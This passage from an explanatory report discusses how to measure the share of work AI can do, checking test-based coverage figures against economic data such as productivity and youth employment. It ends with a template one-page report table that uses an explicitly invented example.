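Burnell and colleagues propose a profile similar to Hendrycks and colleagues', with ten faculties that include attention, learning and social cognition. They would show where each system's scores fall among those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and how uncertain each score is. They present only hypothetical profiles, because good tests for several faculties don't exist yet. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, and say that ability tests can't replace tests of the actual work. That seems right, because a profile helps to explain why a system fails at sales, but finding out whether it fails requires testing it on sales work.

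### Economic data as an outside check

Economic data are a useful check on coverage figures because they don't depend on anyone's choice of test tasks or graders. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), last updated on 10 August, follows 12 series that should change if AI transforms the US economy. The Lab defines transformation as explosive growth in which machines and software replace labour so well that adding more of them is enough to keep the economy growing. As of May 2026, seven series showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. The Lab doesn't consider the evidence decisive overall.

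Even the strong evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of the two strong series, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, is still rising, but it has been rising for a long time. One of the mild series, computing equipment's share of all business equipment, has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Companies raise that share when they buy chips, whether or not the chips do work that people would otherwise do. Productivity growth, which would be more direct evidence, shows no break from recent years.

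The Lab's payroll data, from 25,000 firms, show that since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Declines among the young are larger where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI than where they work alongside it. But researchers disagree about the cause. A Danish study found the same age pattern but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

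None of this rules out high coverage, because the tasks AI can't do could still hold back growth, as in the bottleneck model. Economic data also lag behind ability, because employers have to adopt a system before it can affect output or jobs. The share of working hours saved is roughly

coverage × share of that work where employers use AI × share of time saved

If AI can do 25% of all work, employers use it for a tenth of that work, and it halves the time needed there, it saves 1.25% of all working hours. If coverage doubles to 50% in a year and the other two figures stay the same, the savings rise only to 2.5%. An economist could easily mistake that increase of 1.25 percentage points for an ordinary good year of productivity growth.

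If productivity and hiring have barely changed, that is therefore weak evidence against a new coverage figure, but it becomes stronger the longer they stay flat. If they barely changed during five years in which tests put coverage at 60%, at a small fraction of what people charge, the testers should suspect that their tasks are too easy or their standard too low. A sharp rise in productivity across many occupations would suggest that AI can do much more than the tests show.

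### A one-page report

The example column describes an invented test of computer-based work, using the 500 tasks from earlier in this section.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim, with its date | AI can do most US computer-based work unaided in December 2026 |
| System | Model, scaffold and test date | Best public agent, tested in November 2026 |
| Task set | Source, year, sampling method and exclusions | 500 tasks drawn at random from workers' weeks in 2025, excluding physical work |
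| Weights | Wages, hours or count | Wages |
| Success standard | Quality, editing allowed and reliability | Usable without edits in at least 4 of 5 runs |
| Budget per task | Limit on money and time, including retries | 10% of what a person would charge, up to 24 hours |
| Grading | Who graded, how much, and how a second professional scored | Experts in each occupation graded every task; a second professional passed 85% |
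| Coverage now | Share of the task set, with its range | 52% (48% to 56%) |
| Coverage at a stricter standard | The same tasks with a higher bar | 35% in 5 of 5 runs |
| Coverage a year earlier | Same tasks, standard and budget | 43% |
| Changes in tasks | Gained, lost and done better | 60 gained, 15 lost, 80 of the other 200 done better |
| Improvement rate | Points a year overall and log-odds a year for each field | 9 points (±3.3); log-odds from 0.1 in sales to 1.2 in bookkeeping |
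| Profile | Success rate in each field, including the weakest | 91% in bookkeeping, 12% in sales |
| Leakage check | Results on fresh tasks | 50% of 250 fresh tasks |
| Untested work | Its share, and the limits on total coverage | 54% of wages untested, so total coverage is between 24% and 78% |
| Economic check | Latest indicators and their date | No clear change in productivity by May 2026 |
| Conclusion | Whether the evidence supports the claim | Not established, because the range for coverage includes figures below half |
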